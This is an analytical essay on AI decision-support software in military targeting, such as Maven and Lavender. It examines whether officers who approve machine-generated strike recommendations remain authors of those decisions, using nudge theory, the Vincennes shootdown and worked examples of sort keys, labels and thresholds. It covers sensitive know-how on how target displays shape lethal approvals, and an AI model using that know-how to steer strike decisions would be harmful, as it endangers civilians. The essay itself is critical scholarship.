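# The argument that target recommendations cannot be presented neutrally

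## Machine target recommendations and the person who approves them

Armed forces increasingly use software to find things to attack. Programs search satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and other intelligence for people and objects of military interest, and present the results to staff as target recommendations. Each recommendation is a proposal to consider attacking a particular person or object, usually with a score, a short description and a place in a list. An officer then approves or rejects it. Commanders who use these tools stress that last step. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision software, opens with his statement. Lawyers, soldiers and researchers disagree about how much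 the final decision is worth when software has done most of the work before it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and gives a person information or recommendations, leaving the decision to that person. Some of these systems predate modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives as older examples tools that help air-defence crews detect objects in the sky and a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such programs follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, which lets them handle messier material but makes it hard to see how they reached a given result. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard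 and Bruun, 2025) sorts the work of these systems into describing (such as flagging relevant information), predicting (such as where enemy troops will move) and recommending, which includes nominating targets. A single system may do one or all of these.

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. For Blanchard and Bruun, it differs from a decision-support system in large part because of how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. How well that person guards against harm therefore depends on their ability to spot a bad recommendation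 and overrule it.

The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. The same system can fall on either side of the line depending on its setting. A crew that approved all engagements in manual mode without checking them would get much the same results as auto-fire, but more slowly.

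### From a satellite image to a strike

The best-documented decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system puts many kinds of intelligence on one map, and in 2024 the version at Central Command drew on 179 data sources. The system also uses language models. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude helping planners sort information and choose targets and priorities. The most detailed public accounts of Maven's daily use cover the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2023. This army formation developed the targeting version of Maven through a series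 of exercises.

Suppose a satellite passes over an area where the XVIII Airborne Corps expects to find missile launchers. Computer-vision software, which learns to recognise types of object in pictures, processes the image and draws a yellow box around a suspected launcher on the operator's screen. A targeting officer at the corps explains in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* that the artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts all see these detections in real time. They accept or reject them, and their answers help to improve the model.

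The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) define a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for possible engagement, and they want every target tied to the commander's objectives. A detection is not yet a target in this sense, so at the corps the same officer and analysts check each one against documents the commander has already approved, which list the targets most worth hitting, set standards for selecting them, and give guidance on how to attack them. Detections that pass go to a page called Target Workbench, where staff nominate and prioritize targets.

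Planned air strikes follow a slower process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle, with about 24 hours spent developing, nominating and ranking targets for a single prioritised list. Planners have mostly built that list in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies end up not matching. Bad presentation could therefore get people killed well before any model ranked targets, because someone working from an old copy might still see a building marked as a target after a colleague had moved it to the no-strike list.

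Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that American intelligence agencies vet proposed targets, and that the electronic folder on each must contain at least some consideration of collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property, before vetting can begin. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an invented but realistic example of how AI enters at the review stage. Analysts receive a ranked target list with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each entry. One analyst picks a target and asks the system for ways to strike it. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again, this time allowing only forces already in position. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. The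 targeting officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must now weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. All three start from options and a damage estimate produced by the same system.

The military chain of command approves most strikes. But a target that carries a high risk of collateral damage or diplomatic trouble can count as "sensitive", and the strike then needs approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense. In an exercise in January 2023, the corps showed that it could complete this review within two hours using Maven's tools.

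Once a target is approved, the software can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons that might strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After a person approves the choice, the system sends the order to the unit that will fire. Analysts then study new imagery on the same platform to assess the damage. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, notes that Maven can restrict data and change the interface according to the user's role and security clearance, so a commander may approve a strike after seeing a very different view from the one the analyst had.

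### How much these tools do now

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test of this way of working for American forces. CSIS reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system. By 6 April, the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Over 38 days, that averages roughly 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. A senior Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that the number of people with access to Maven grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

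The strike totals include targets of every origin, so they can't be used to count how many a machine first suggested. There is less evidence on that number. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that American forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours during the early phases of recent operations, and that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of them.

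Fewer people now handle each target, too. Probasco found that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. If 20 people split that work evenly, with one person per decision, each decision would get 72 seconds. The real division of labour is surely less even, but the figure gives a rough idea of the pace the army wants.

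### What the law asks of the officer

An officer who approves a strike has three duties under the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires the officer to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the officer expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

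No formula determines whether harm is "excessive". Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, and they leave commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement. For an officer using a decision-support system, much of that information is what the screen shows and what the officer has time to look up.

On the first day of the Iran war, American forces hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, 120 of them children. As of late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry, and how far AI contributed remains uncertain. Woodcock and Dorsey, drawing on press reports and the testimony of a former intelligence analyst, think the root cause was an old database entry that staff knew to be unreliable. In their view, the software may not have created the error, but it quickly carried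 it into an operational decision and left people fewer chances to catch it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot then use lack of time as a legal defence.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons. It means that people must exercise real, not merely formal, judgement and control over the use of force. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has only formal control.

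For years hardly anyone thought to require human control of recommendation tools, because a tool that only recommends seems to leave control with the person using it. American policy still reflects this assumption. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They think the omission rests on a mistake, since these systems structure the choice before the human comes to it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reach a similar view from reports of Israel's war in Gaza. They argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.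 The Israeli military says that it uses its systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that people corroborate and review each target afterwards.

Pace is the other reason. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that meaningful human control over what forces strike is becoming harder to ensure because operators have so little time to review the intelligence behind each target. CSIS analysts are more optimistic. They note that people can check the AI's labels within Maven, and infer that staffs can work faster without losing rigour or quality of judgement. But the quality of that check depends on how long the person has and on what the screen makes easy to notice.

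### Whose decision it is

Control is what the officer can bring about or prevent. Authorship is a narrower idea. A person is the author of a decision when it is their own, so that it expresses their judgement and they can answer for it.

Suppose two officers receive the same recommendation to strike a warehouse that the software has marked as a weapons store with high confidence. The first asks how old the imagery is, checks what stands next door, considers whether destroying the building now would gain enough to justify the risk to people nearby, and approves. The second sees that the warehouse is next on the list and that the lawyer has not objected, and approves. The log records two identical approvals, but only the first officer could explain why the strike seemed right and what would have changed her mind. Blanchard and Bruun warn of the human who becomes a "passive approver", and Woodcock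 and Dorsey believe that current tools push operators towards this role, in which they ratify outputs instead of questioning the underlying intelligence. That pressure does not excuse the second officer, who may have to answer for failing to weigh the strike.

The first officer, who most people would say made her own decision, also began from a screen that someone else had arranged. She noticed the warehouse because it was near the top of a list, under a label she had not chosen, with some facts visible and others a few clicks away. She considered the strike carefully, but only as the display presented it. If the software determines how the options look, it is unclear whose decision the approval is.

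## The argument that no presentation is neutral

One reply to that worry, taken from a debate about school lunches, is that the problem is not specific to software. Anyone who presents a choice has to present it in some way, and the presentation affects what people choose. If that were enough to stop a decision from being the officer's own, then no decision a commander made after listening to a briefing would be the commander's own either.

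### Carolyn's cafeteria

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the cafeteria example famous in their book *Nudge*. In the passage reprinted as Thrive Global's *The Cafeteria*, a woman called Carolyn runs food services for a large city school system and varies how schools display their food. Some put desserts first and others put them last, and some have French fries at eye level while others have carrot sticks. She finds that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent without changing the menu. Thaler and Sunstein made up Carolyn and her results, but real cafeterias also have to arrange their food somehow, and any arrangement will affect what some children eat.

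Her friends and colleagues suggest five policies. She could arrange the food to make the students best off, arrange it at random, try to match what the children would choose on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. If what children pick depends on the layout, there may be no layout-independent choices for her to match, although matching their own choices sounds the most respectful and is probably what most people mean by a neutral display. Thaler and Sunstein grant that a random order is neutral in one sense, though it leaves some schools with less healthy diets than others. They conclude that there is "no such thing as a 'neutral' design".

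Thaler and Sunstein had gone further in an earlier paper, *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), which used a company cafeteria to argue that planners often cannot avoid some form of paternalism, meaning an attempt to steer people for their own good. The paper also gave a real case, in which initial enrolment in an employer's retirement savings plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when the employer enrolled new staff automatically instead of waiting for them to sign up. The employer has to have some rule, and making everyone tick "yes" or "no" is just another rule with its own effect on enrolment.

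Sunstein later relied mostly on a weaker claim. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) insists that choice architecture, the background against which people choose, is inevitable and never entirely neutral. But he allows that a government can avoid some paternalism, for instance by dropping educational campaigns. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) similarly argues that a great deal of nudging, which steers people while leaving them free to go their own way, is inevitable, but that some is optional.

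All of this defends Carolyn for arranging the food to influence what the children eat. It leaves open whether a child who takes the carrots has made her own choice, and that is the question that matters for the officer at the screen, who is choosing as the child is.

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) replies to critics who thought that nudges threaten human agency. He answers that people keep their agency because they can still choose otherwise, and that they always exercise it within some choice architecture. Being free to choose otherwise is not enough for authorship of a decision, since an officer who approves a strike on a warehouse because it is next on the list could also have rejected it. The targeting argument depends on Sunstein's more useful observation that people always choose within some choice architecture.

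### The argument applied to targeting

Applied to the officer's screen, the argument has six steps:

1. Every display orders, words and highlights its options.
2. Any such arrangement changes what some officers choose.
3. So arrangement influences every decision that an officer makes from a display.
4. If that influence by itself defeated authorship, no decision made from a display or a staff briefing would have an author.
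5. Some of those decisions do have an author.
6. So framing does not by itself defeat authorship.

This argument is a reconstruction, parts of which different authors have published. Those who assert something like steps 1 to 3 for military software mostly do so as a warning. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* holds that these systems often significantly influence their users' decisions. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes aircraft with minutes of fuel left and a screen full of structures, on which the software highlights one building. "What the model elevates becomes the decision," he writes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites psychological studies in which framing decisively influenced choices, and treats the weakening of human deliberation as a risk to meaningful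 human control. Steps 4 to 6 are closest to Sunstein's point about agency, which he made about consumers and citizens, not people approving air strikes.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. The analysts in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario work from a ranked list, and someone had to decide what to rank it by. Even on a bare map, the symbols must have some size and colour.

Step 2 is a claim about how people behave. It has to compare one display with another, because Carolyn's case suggests that people never choose without some presentation of the facts. The claim is therefore that, for any display, there is another possible display of the same facts under which some officers would have decided differently. The military evidence is still limited. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel in which adding explanations to a targeting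 tool reduced their aversion to its advice, but explanations add information as well as changing the presentation.

Even with that wording, step 3 doesn't quite follow, because some decisions would come out the same on any reasonable display. If the screen shows a working hospital with no sign of military use, nearly every officer will reject the strike wherever the entry sits in the list. Step 2 implies that arrangement could have made a difference to some officers in some cases, and so that officers always decide under conditions that can sway them, but it doesn't imply that arrangement changed the outcome of every decision.

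The argument still works if "influence" means only this kind of exposure, provided that it means the same in step 4. But a critic can then say that the worry was always about the officer who approved a strike and would have rejected it had the list been in a different order, not about exposure. To answer that critic, a defender needs step 5 to cover some decisions that the arrangement actually changed. Suppose a commander hears two plans, weighs both honestly and picks the one the briefer presented first, but would have picked the other had the order been reversed. This commander is much less obviously the author of the choice than commanders in general are of theirs.

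### Three senses of "neutral"

The claim that no display is neutral can mean several things, which a distinction from political philosophy helps to separate. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten asks whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. He distinguishes neutrality in a policy's intention, in the policy itself and in its effects. This division also applies well to software. A display is neutral in intention if its designer does not aim to lead users to a particular choice, neutral in treatment if it presents every option in the same way, and neutral in effect if it changes no one's choice.

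A display can be neutral in intention but not in other respects. Patten's example is a state that makes the majority religion official without any view on whether that religion is true, because it expects the association to strengthen public respect for the state. The state does not intend to favour any religion as such, but most people would say that its policy favours one. Similarly, an engineer might sort a target list by the model's confidence because that number is already in the database. The engineer has no wish to see any particular target struck, but one ends up at the top of the first page and another at the bottom of the fourth.

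Presenting all targets the same way doesn't guarantee a neutral effect. If a display puts every proposed target in an identical red box with identical wording, the red might still make officers readier to approve all of them. The display would then favour striking over not striking, even though it treats the targets alike.

The argument requires only the claim that no presentation is neutral in effect, which appears in steps 2 and 3. It doesn't depend on denying neutrality in treatment, although step 1 seems to involve such a denial because something has to come first in a list. If a designer shuffled the list to give every target an equal chance of the top place, the result would still be an arrangement and could still affect what officers chose. A presentation could also be neutral in intention without contradicting any of the steps.

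The claim that no presentation is neutral is much less sweeping than it sounds. Sunstein himself writes that choice architects can aspire to "important kinds of neutrality", such as neutrality between religions or between men and women. A targeting display could likewise apply the same standard of evidence to people of every religion before it labels them combatants. It would then be neutral between religions even if the label swayed every officer who saw it.

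More neutrality is not always better. Patten thinks the state owes people neutrality because it gives them a fair chance to live by their own values, and that the state does not owe it to every way of life. Neutrality in displays is limited in the same way, since nobody has a reason to want a weapons store and a clinic to look equally suitable for attack.

Intention matters for a different reason. Many critics of nudging think deliberate influence adds a threat to autonomy that accidental influence does not, because it can make one person's action depend on another's will. Suppose a contractor wants more approvals, perhaps because the customer judges the product by the number of strikes it supports, and chooses colours and wording to get them. Steps 1 to 6 concern influence whether or not it is intended, so they do not settle whether the contractor acted wrongly.

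### What is inevitable

People have also used the word "inevitable" to make several different claims. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, complain that supporters of nudging have called paternalism, nudging and choice architecture inevitable almost interchangeably. Their broadest term is "choice environment", which means any setting that affects what people choose, whether or not anyone has thought about it. It becomes choice architecture only when someone has modified it knowing how the change will affect behaviour. A nudge, as Thaler and Sunstein define it, is choice architecture that people can easily resist and that aims to make them better off by their own judgement.

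Carolyn can avoid paternalism by laying out the food for profit, and she can avoid nudging by putting desserts so far away that the layout is no longer easy to resist. But she cannot stop the children from responding to their surroundings. Ivanković and Moles accept that this kind of influence is inevitable, "but trivially so", because the opponents of nudging never denied it. Those opponents object to the inference that, because some influence is inevitable, planners should use it to promote people's welfare. They think this inference begs the question.

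On a targeting screen, a list ordered by when reports arrived is a choice environment, but it is not choice architecture if nobody considered how the order would affect officers. The display becomes choice architecture if a designer learns from tests that officers reject more strikes when the estimate of civilian harm comes first, and moves the estimate for that reason. Paternalism is hardly an issue here, because the people who stand to gain or lose most from steering the officer are usually those near the target.

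Sunstein's claim that choice architecture is inevitable still holds because he defines the term more broadly, to include settings that no one designed. He writes that there can be choice architecture without choice architects. On the narrower definition, which excludes such settings, an armed force could sometimes avoid choice architecture, although Ivanković and Moles argue that designers can no longer avoid it once they can reliably predict the effects of each available layout.

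Mitchell, a critic whom Ivanković and Moles discuss, challenges the claim that influence itself is unavoidable, pointing out that people can overcome it. Simply asking people for reasons can reduce the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. Ivanković and Moles don't dispute this finding, but reply that people's attention is limited. They imagine a school student who reads cafeteria posters about how layouts affect his choices, heeds them for a while, and then stops noticing them as exams approach. The reply seems even stronger for an officer reviewing dozens of targets in a shift. The officer might examine the tenth recommendation closely enough to overcome its framing, but is unlikely to do this for all of them.

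Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, agrees that planners can avoid steering people on purpose. A city could design a park purely for beauty and cost. The design would still affect what visitors do, but nobody would have chosen it for that effect. Grill argues that this kind of restraint has no special moral value. For example, if someone picks the more effective of two warning signs for a power station, the intention to change what people do does not make the choice worse.

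He replaces the argument from inevitability with what he calls an argument from non-neutrality. No layout in an artificial environment is morally neutral, so if changing a layout would have no drawbacks, leaving it alone needs as much justification as changing it. A targeting staff that could easily change a sort order inherited from an old spreadsheet would therefore need to justify keeping it as much as replacing it.

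### Where the argument overreaches

Grill's conclusion is more demanding than the tempting inference that, because every display has some influence, no display is worse than another. Thaler and Sunstein come close to this inference when they argue that both enrolment rules for retirement plans alter choices, so neither is more objectionable as meddling than the other. But in the same essay they propose comparing such rules by their costs and benefits, and they ask whether anyone would defend a cafeteria director who set out to make customers as obese as possible. If all layouts were equally good, Carolyn would have no reason to turn down the bribes.

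Suppose two displays hold the same facts about the same targets. One shows the estimate of civilian harm next to the approve button, while the other keeps it on a separate page that the officer has to open. Both influence the officer, but the second is worse if it leads officers to approve strikes they would have rejected with the estimate in view. Its designer can't defend it by pointing out that the other display influences people too. Talbert similarly complains that if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, approval becomes the default. Ivanković and Moles leave room for such complaints. Their version of the argument is meant to answer the objection that someone arranged the choice at all, so people can still object to what the arrangement promotes.

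A second overreach is to read step 6 as showing that framing never matters to authorship. Steps 3 and 5 together establish only that at least one decision was both influenced by arrangement and authored by someone. This refutes the claim that influenced decisions never have authors, but it doesn't establish that they always do. Similarly, many tired people make decisions that are their own, but a person can be too tired to really decide anything. Some framing may likewise be so strong, or so well hidden, that the officer who approves the strike is no longer the author of that decision.

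Talbert distinguishes giving too much weight to one of several visible options from never seeing the others, which he thinks is the more important problem. The argument doesn't address this second problem. When software filters out the competing explanations for what a building is and shows only its best guess, the officer loses information that no reordering or recolouring of the display can restore. The argument's steps are about how a display presents the options it includes. A defender could call omission an extreme case of low prominence, since an entry on page 200 of a list is effectively missing, but would need a further argument to extend the steps to missing options.

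### Who can reject step 5

The most thorough way to resist the conclusion is to deny that any decision made from a display or a briefing has an author. Someone could hold this because they think upbringing, mood and circumstance shape what people do so much that nobody is ever the author of anything. That view is consistent, but it gives no reason to worry about targeting software in particular. It also implies that no commander in history was the author of an order to attack.

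A more common view is that the problem lies in how military forces now use AI tools. Talbert describes a person who merely confirms the model's output as "structurally present but functionally absent". Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure, limits on human thinking and the opacity of the system can together marginalize human agency, even though a person formally keeps authority over the use of force. On a strong reading, no one counts as the author of an approval given in these conditions.

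Neither view contradicts step 5 as stated, because the step requires only that some decisions have authors, and those could all come from slow briefings on paper. A critic could insist on considering AI displays separately, and say that framing does defeat authorship there, so those approvals have no author. But the critic then has to explain why a ranked list on a screen defeats authorship when a ranked list in a briefing folder does not. The possible answers are that the officer has too little time, can't see how the machine reached its result, or has stopped evaluating the target at all. Each of these is a factor beyond framing, so a critic who relies on them can accept step 6 and still believe that many of the approvals in a fast-moving war have no author.

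## What a targeting display has to order, label and highlight

The first step of the argument is that every display orders, words and highlights its options. One way to test this is to try to build a display that does none of these things. Some of the choices are unavoidable, because a designer who refuses to make them ends up making them anyway, but others are only customary and a working display could do without them.

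Suppose a military staff is considering four possible targets. For each one, the software stores the probability that it is a valid target, the military advantage of destroying it (from 0 to 10), the expected number of civilian deaths from a strike, and the number of hours left to strike.

| Candidate | Probability of being a valid target | Military advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Hours available |
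|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 5 | 6 | 48 |
| B | 0.81 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 0.70 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| D | 0.88 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### Choosing an order

A list needs a sort key, the quantity that determines which candidate comes first. Any of the four columns could be the key, and each puts a different candidate on top.

| Sort key | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | A, D, B, C |
| Greatest advantage | C, B, A, D |
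| Fewest civilian deaths | B, C, D, A |
| Least time left | D, B, C, A |

Candidate A comes first when the list is sorted by probability and last when it is sorted by civilian deaths. Alphabetical order also puts A first, so it has the same effect as sorting by probability, even though it may not look like a ranking. Alphabetical order also depends on how the letters were assigned. If the software names candidates as it finds them, alphabetical order is the order of discovery.

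Combining the columns into one score doesn't avoid the choice either, because the designer then has to pick a weight instead of a column. Suppose the software multiplies advantage by probability and then subtracts a weight, w, for each expected civilian death. C scores 6.3 − w and B scores 4.86, and neither A nor D comes first at any weight. C comes first if w is below 1.44, and B comes first if it is above.

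According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders in that war could have the Maven Smart System list targets by criteria such as radar station, missile battery or senior commander, and rank them by strategic importance. No sensor measures strategic importance, so somebody has to decide what counts towards it.

Target Workbench, the part of Maven where staff nominate targets, relies less on a single ranking. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023) describes a Kanban-style board, where each target is a card that moves between columns as work on it progresses. The columns follow the stages of targeting, and users with the right permissions can sort and group the cards, change the columns and add warnings. Palantir thus leaves much of the ordering to its customer, but an officer who opens the board still sees an order that someone has set up. The officer can also infer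 from a card under "Sent for Approval" that a colleague thought the target worth sending.

A display can do without the customary ranked list, but the officer still has to look at the candidates in some order. Maven's main view is a map, which places each candidate by its location, so no designer has to put A above B. But the map has to open on some area at some scale. If the four candidates lie 50 kilometres apart, a view close enough to show individual buildings can hold only one of them, and the officer will look at the others later or not at all.

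### Where the list stops

When a screen can't show the whole list, the sort order determines which targets the officer sees. If there is room for two rows, sorting by probability shows A and D, while sorting by advantage shows C and B. Two officers using different sorts would see no targets in common, even with the same four candidates in their databases.

With four candidates, the designer can show them all. That is much harder with a system like Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza and which the public knows mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence staff. Those sources said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws on phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, ranks people by how likely they seem to pose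 a threat, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

A ranking of about two million people needs a cut-off before anyone can act on it. Moving that cut-off from the top 1 percent to the top 2 percent would add some 20,000 names. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has likened Gospel, a companion system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets, to a glorified Excel sheet. Even with a spreadsheet, anyone who sorts by score must decide how far down to read.

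Even if the designer sets no cut-off, the officer's time limits how many targets get considered. The US Army's goal implies a pace of 72 seconds per target for each officer in a cell of 20, or 400 targets in an eight-hour shift. Entries further down the list stay in the database, but nobody considers them during that shift.

### What an entry leaves out

Each entry must also leave things out, because no screen can hold everything that is true of a place. The measures CSIS lists for comparing strike options in Maven (time, distance and fuel) all concern the attacking side. Suppose one aircraft could reach candidate C in ten minutes with a large bomb that would probably kill four civilians, and another could reach it in forty minutes with a smaller bomb that would probably kill one. C will be there for 20 hours, so the extra half hour hardly matters. But a comparison limited to time, distance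 and fuel could easily make the first aircraft look better.

The best-known case of a harmful omission predates all of these systems. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was actually climbing. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked it correctly, but Cummings (2006) points out in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the display did not show how fast altitude was changing. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, had to compare readings from different moments and work out the difference in their heads, on paper or on a calculator.

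Subtracting one correct altitude reading from a later one would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the crew member who reported the descent estimated that the aircraft had earlier reached 11,000 feet. It was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. Three others on watch agreed with the report, perhaps without checking for themselves. The captain was badly placed to catch the mistake because the large screens he was probably watching did not show altitude or speed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*.

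It is uncertain how much the missing rate mattered. Cummings blames the shootdown on a badly designed interface. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive. He stressed in his endorsement of the investigation that the aircraft had taken off from an airfield the Iranian military also used, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings. Crowe was defending the captain's decision, so he had a reason to play down any single error, but these other facts would have worried most captains. He still wanted the Navy to look at showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and at putting vital data where the captain would not have to switch between displays. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus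 Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The case falls somewhere between framing and missing information. The altitude readings were available, and the crew could in principle have calculated the rate of change from them, but with less than half a minute to spare they did not have that rate in practice. This gives some support to the idea that omission is an extreme form of low prominence. It doesn't show that the idea holds for facts that nobody could work out from the screen, such as a rival explanation of what a building is for.

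### Words and assumptions

The Vincennes crew also worked from a label. The airliner first appeared as "unidentified assumed hostile", and an operator then identified it as an F-14 fighter. The operator may have picked up another aircraft's signal, because the part of the system that read identification signals did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. Crowe doubted that the misidentification changed the outcome. He argued that without it the airliner would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

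If Crowe was right, the first label had already largely shaped the crew's judgment of the aircraft. It combined a statement that the aircraft was unidentified with an instruction about what to assume. "Unidentified" alone would have been just as accurate. A display needs a name or number for each entry so that two people can be sure they are discussing the same one, but the name doesn't need to include a judgment about what the entry is.

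Armed forces sometimes choose milder words for their own reasons. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American staff passed their finds to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a term meant to stop just short of the legal definition of a target. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes this in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans seem to have chosen the term to stay out of trouble, and it didn't slow the process. By Manson's account, the Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds of an American find.

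Even "detection", the ordinary word for what computer vision produces, suggests that the object is really there, because people normally say they have detected something only if it was. "Possible launcher" would leave that open. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, using the word when he demonstrated Maven in March 2026. He described a few mouse clicks, after which "magically, it becomes a detection".

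A label can also imply more than the model's output supports. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) explains that with Lavender, people define the attributes of a Hamas member, and the machine finds Palestinians who fit and puts their profiles on a layer that users can view. Labelling such a person a Hamas operative presents a resemblance as a fact, and the resemblance may be weak. Lavender's indicators reportedly include communication patterns, nicknames and the use of a device previously linked to militants, and the Lieber Institute at West Point warns that civilians can match these by coincidence. Fortune adds that the system's training data included some civil defence workers, so part of what it learned to recognise was not militancy.

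The magazine +972, whose investigation the AI Incident Database preserves, reported that the army preferred unguided bombs for people Lavender had marked as suspected junior militants, because it did not want to spend expensive munitions on them. Such bombs can bring down a whole building on everyone inside. If the report is accurate, the word "junior" helped to determine how much danger the neighbours were in. One source, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target just to make sure it was male, a check that would not catch a man with the wrong label.

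### When to apply a label

A display that uses a label such as "valid target" also needs a rule for which candidates get it. The usual rule compares the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the candidate really is a valid target, c1 the cost of a wrong label, and c2 the cost of missing a real target by leaving it unlabelled. If the software applies the label, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c1. If it withholds the label, the expected cost is p × c2. Applying the label is the cheaper option when

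(1 − p)c1 < p × c2.

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives c1 < p(c1 + c2), and therefore

p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and all four candidates get the label. If a wrong label is four times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 0.8 and only A, B and D get it. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9 and only A does. The candidates and the model's confidence in each are the same in all three displays. An engineer who keeps the software's default threshold of 0.5 has, in effect, decided that wrongly marking something for attack is no worse than missing a target.

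The rule so far treats a mistake as equally bad whichever candidate it concerns. That is doubtful here, since a mistaken strike on A would probably kill six bystanders, while one on B would probably kill none. Suppose a wrong label is 12 times as bad as a missed target for A, but four times as bad for the others. A's threshold is then 12/13, or about 0.923, and A's probability is just below it. The display now labels only B and D, although A has the highest probability of the four.

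c1 is harder to estimate than it looks from the formula, because it depends on how often officers notice wrong labels. A wrong label that the officer notices doesn't kill anyone. The designer therefore can't set the threshold well without knowing how people respond to the label.

The formula also works only if the score is a probability. Lavender's score reportedly reflected how many characteristics a person shared with known militants. A score of 80 doesn't mean that 80 out of 100 people with that score are militants. Someone would have to check the scores against cases where the truth is known before the formula could give a sensible threshold.

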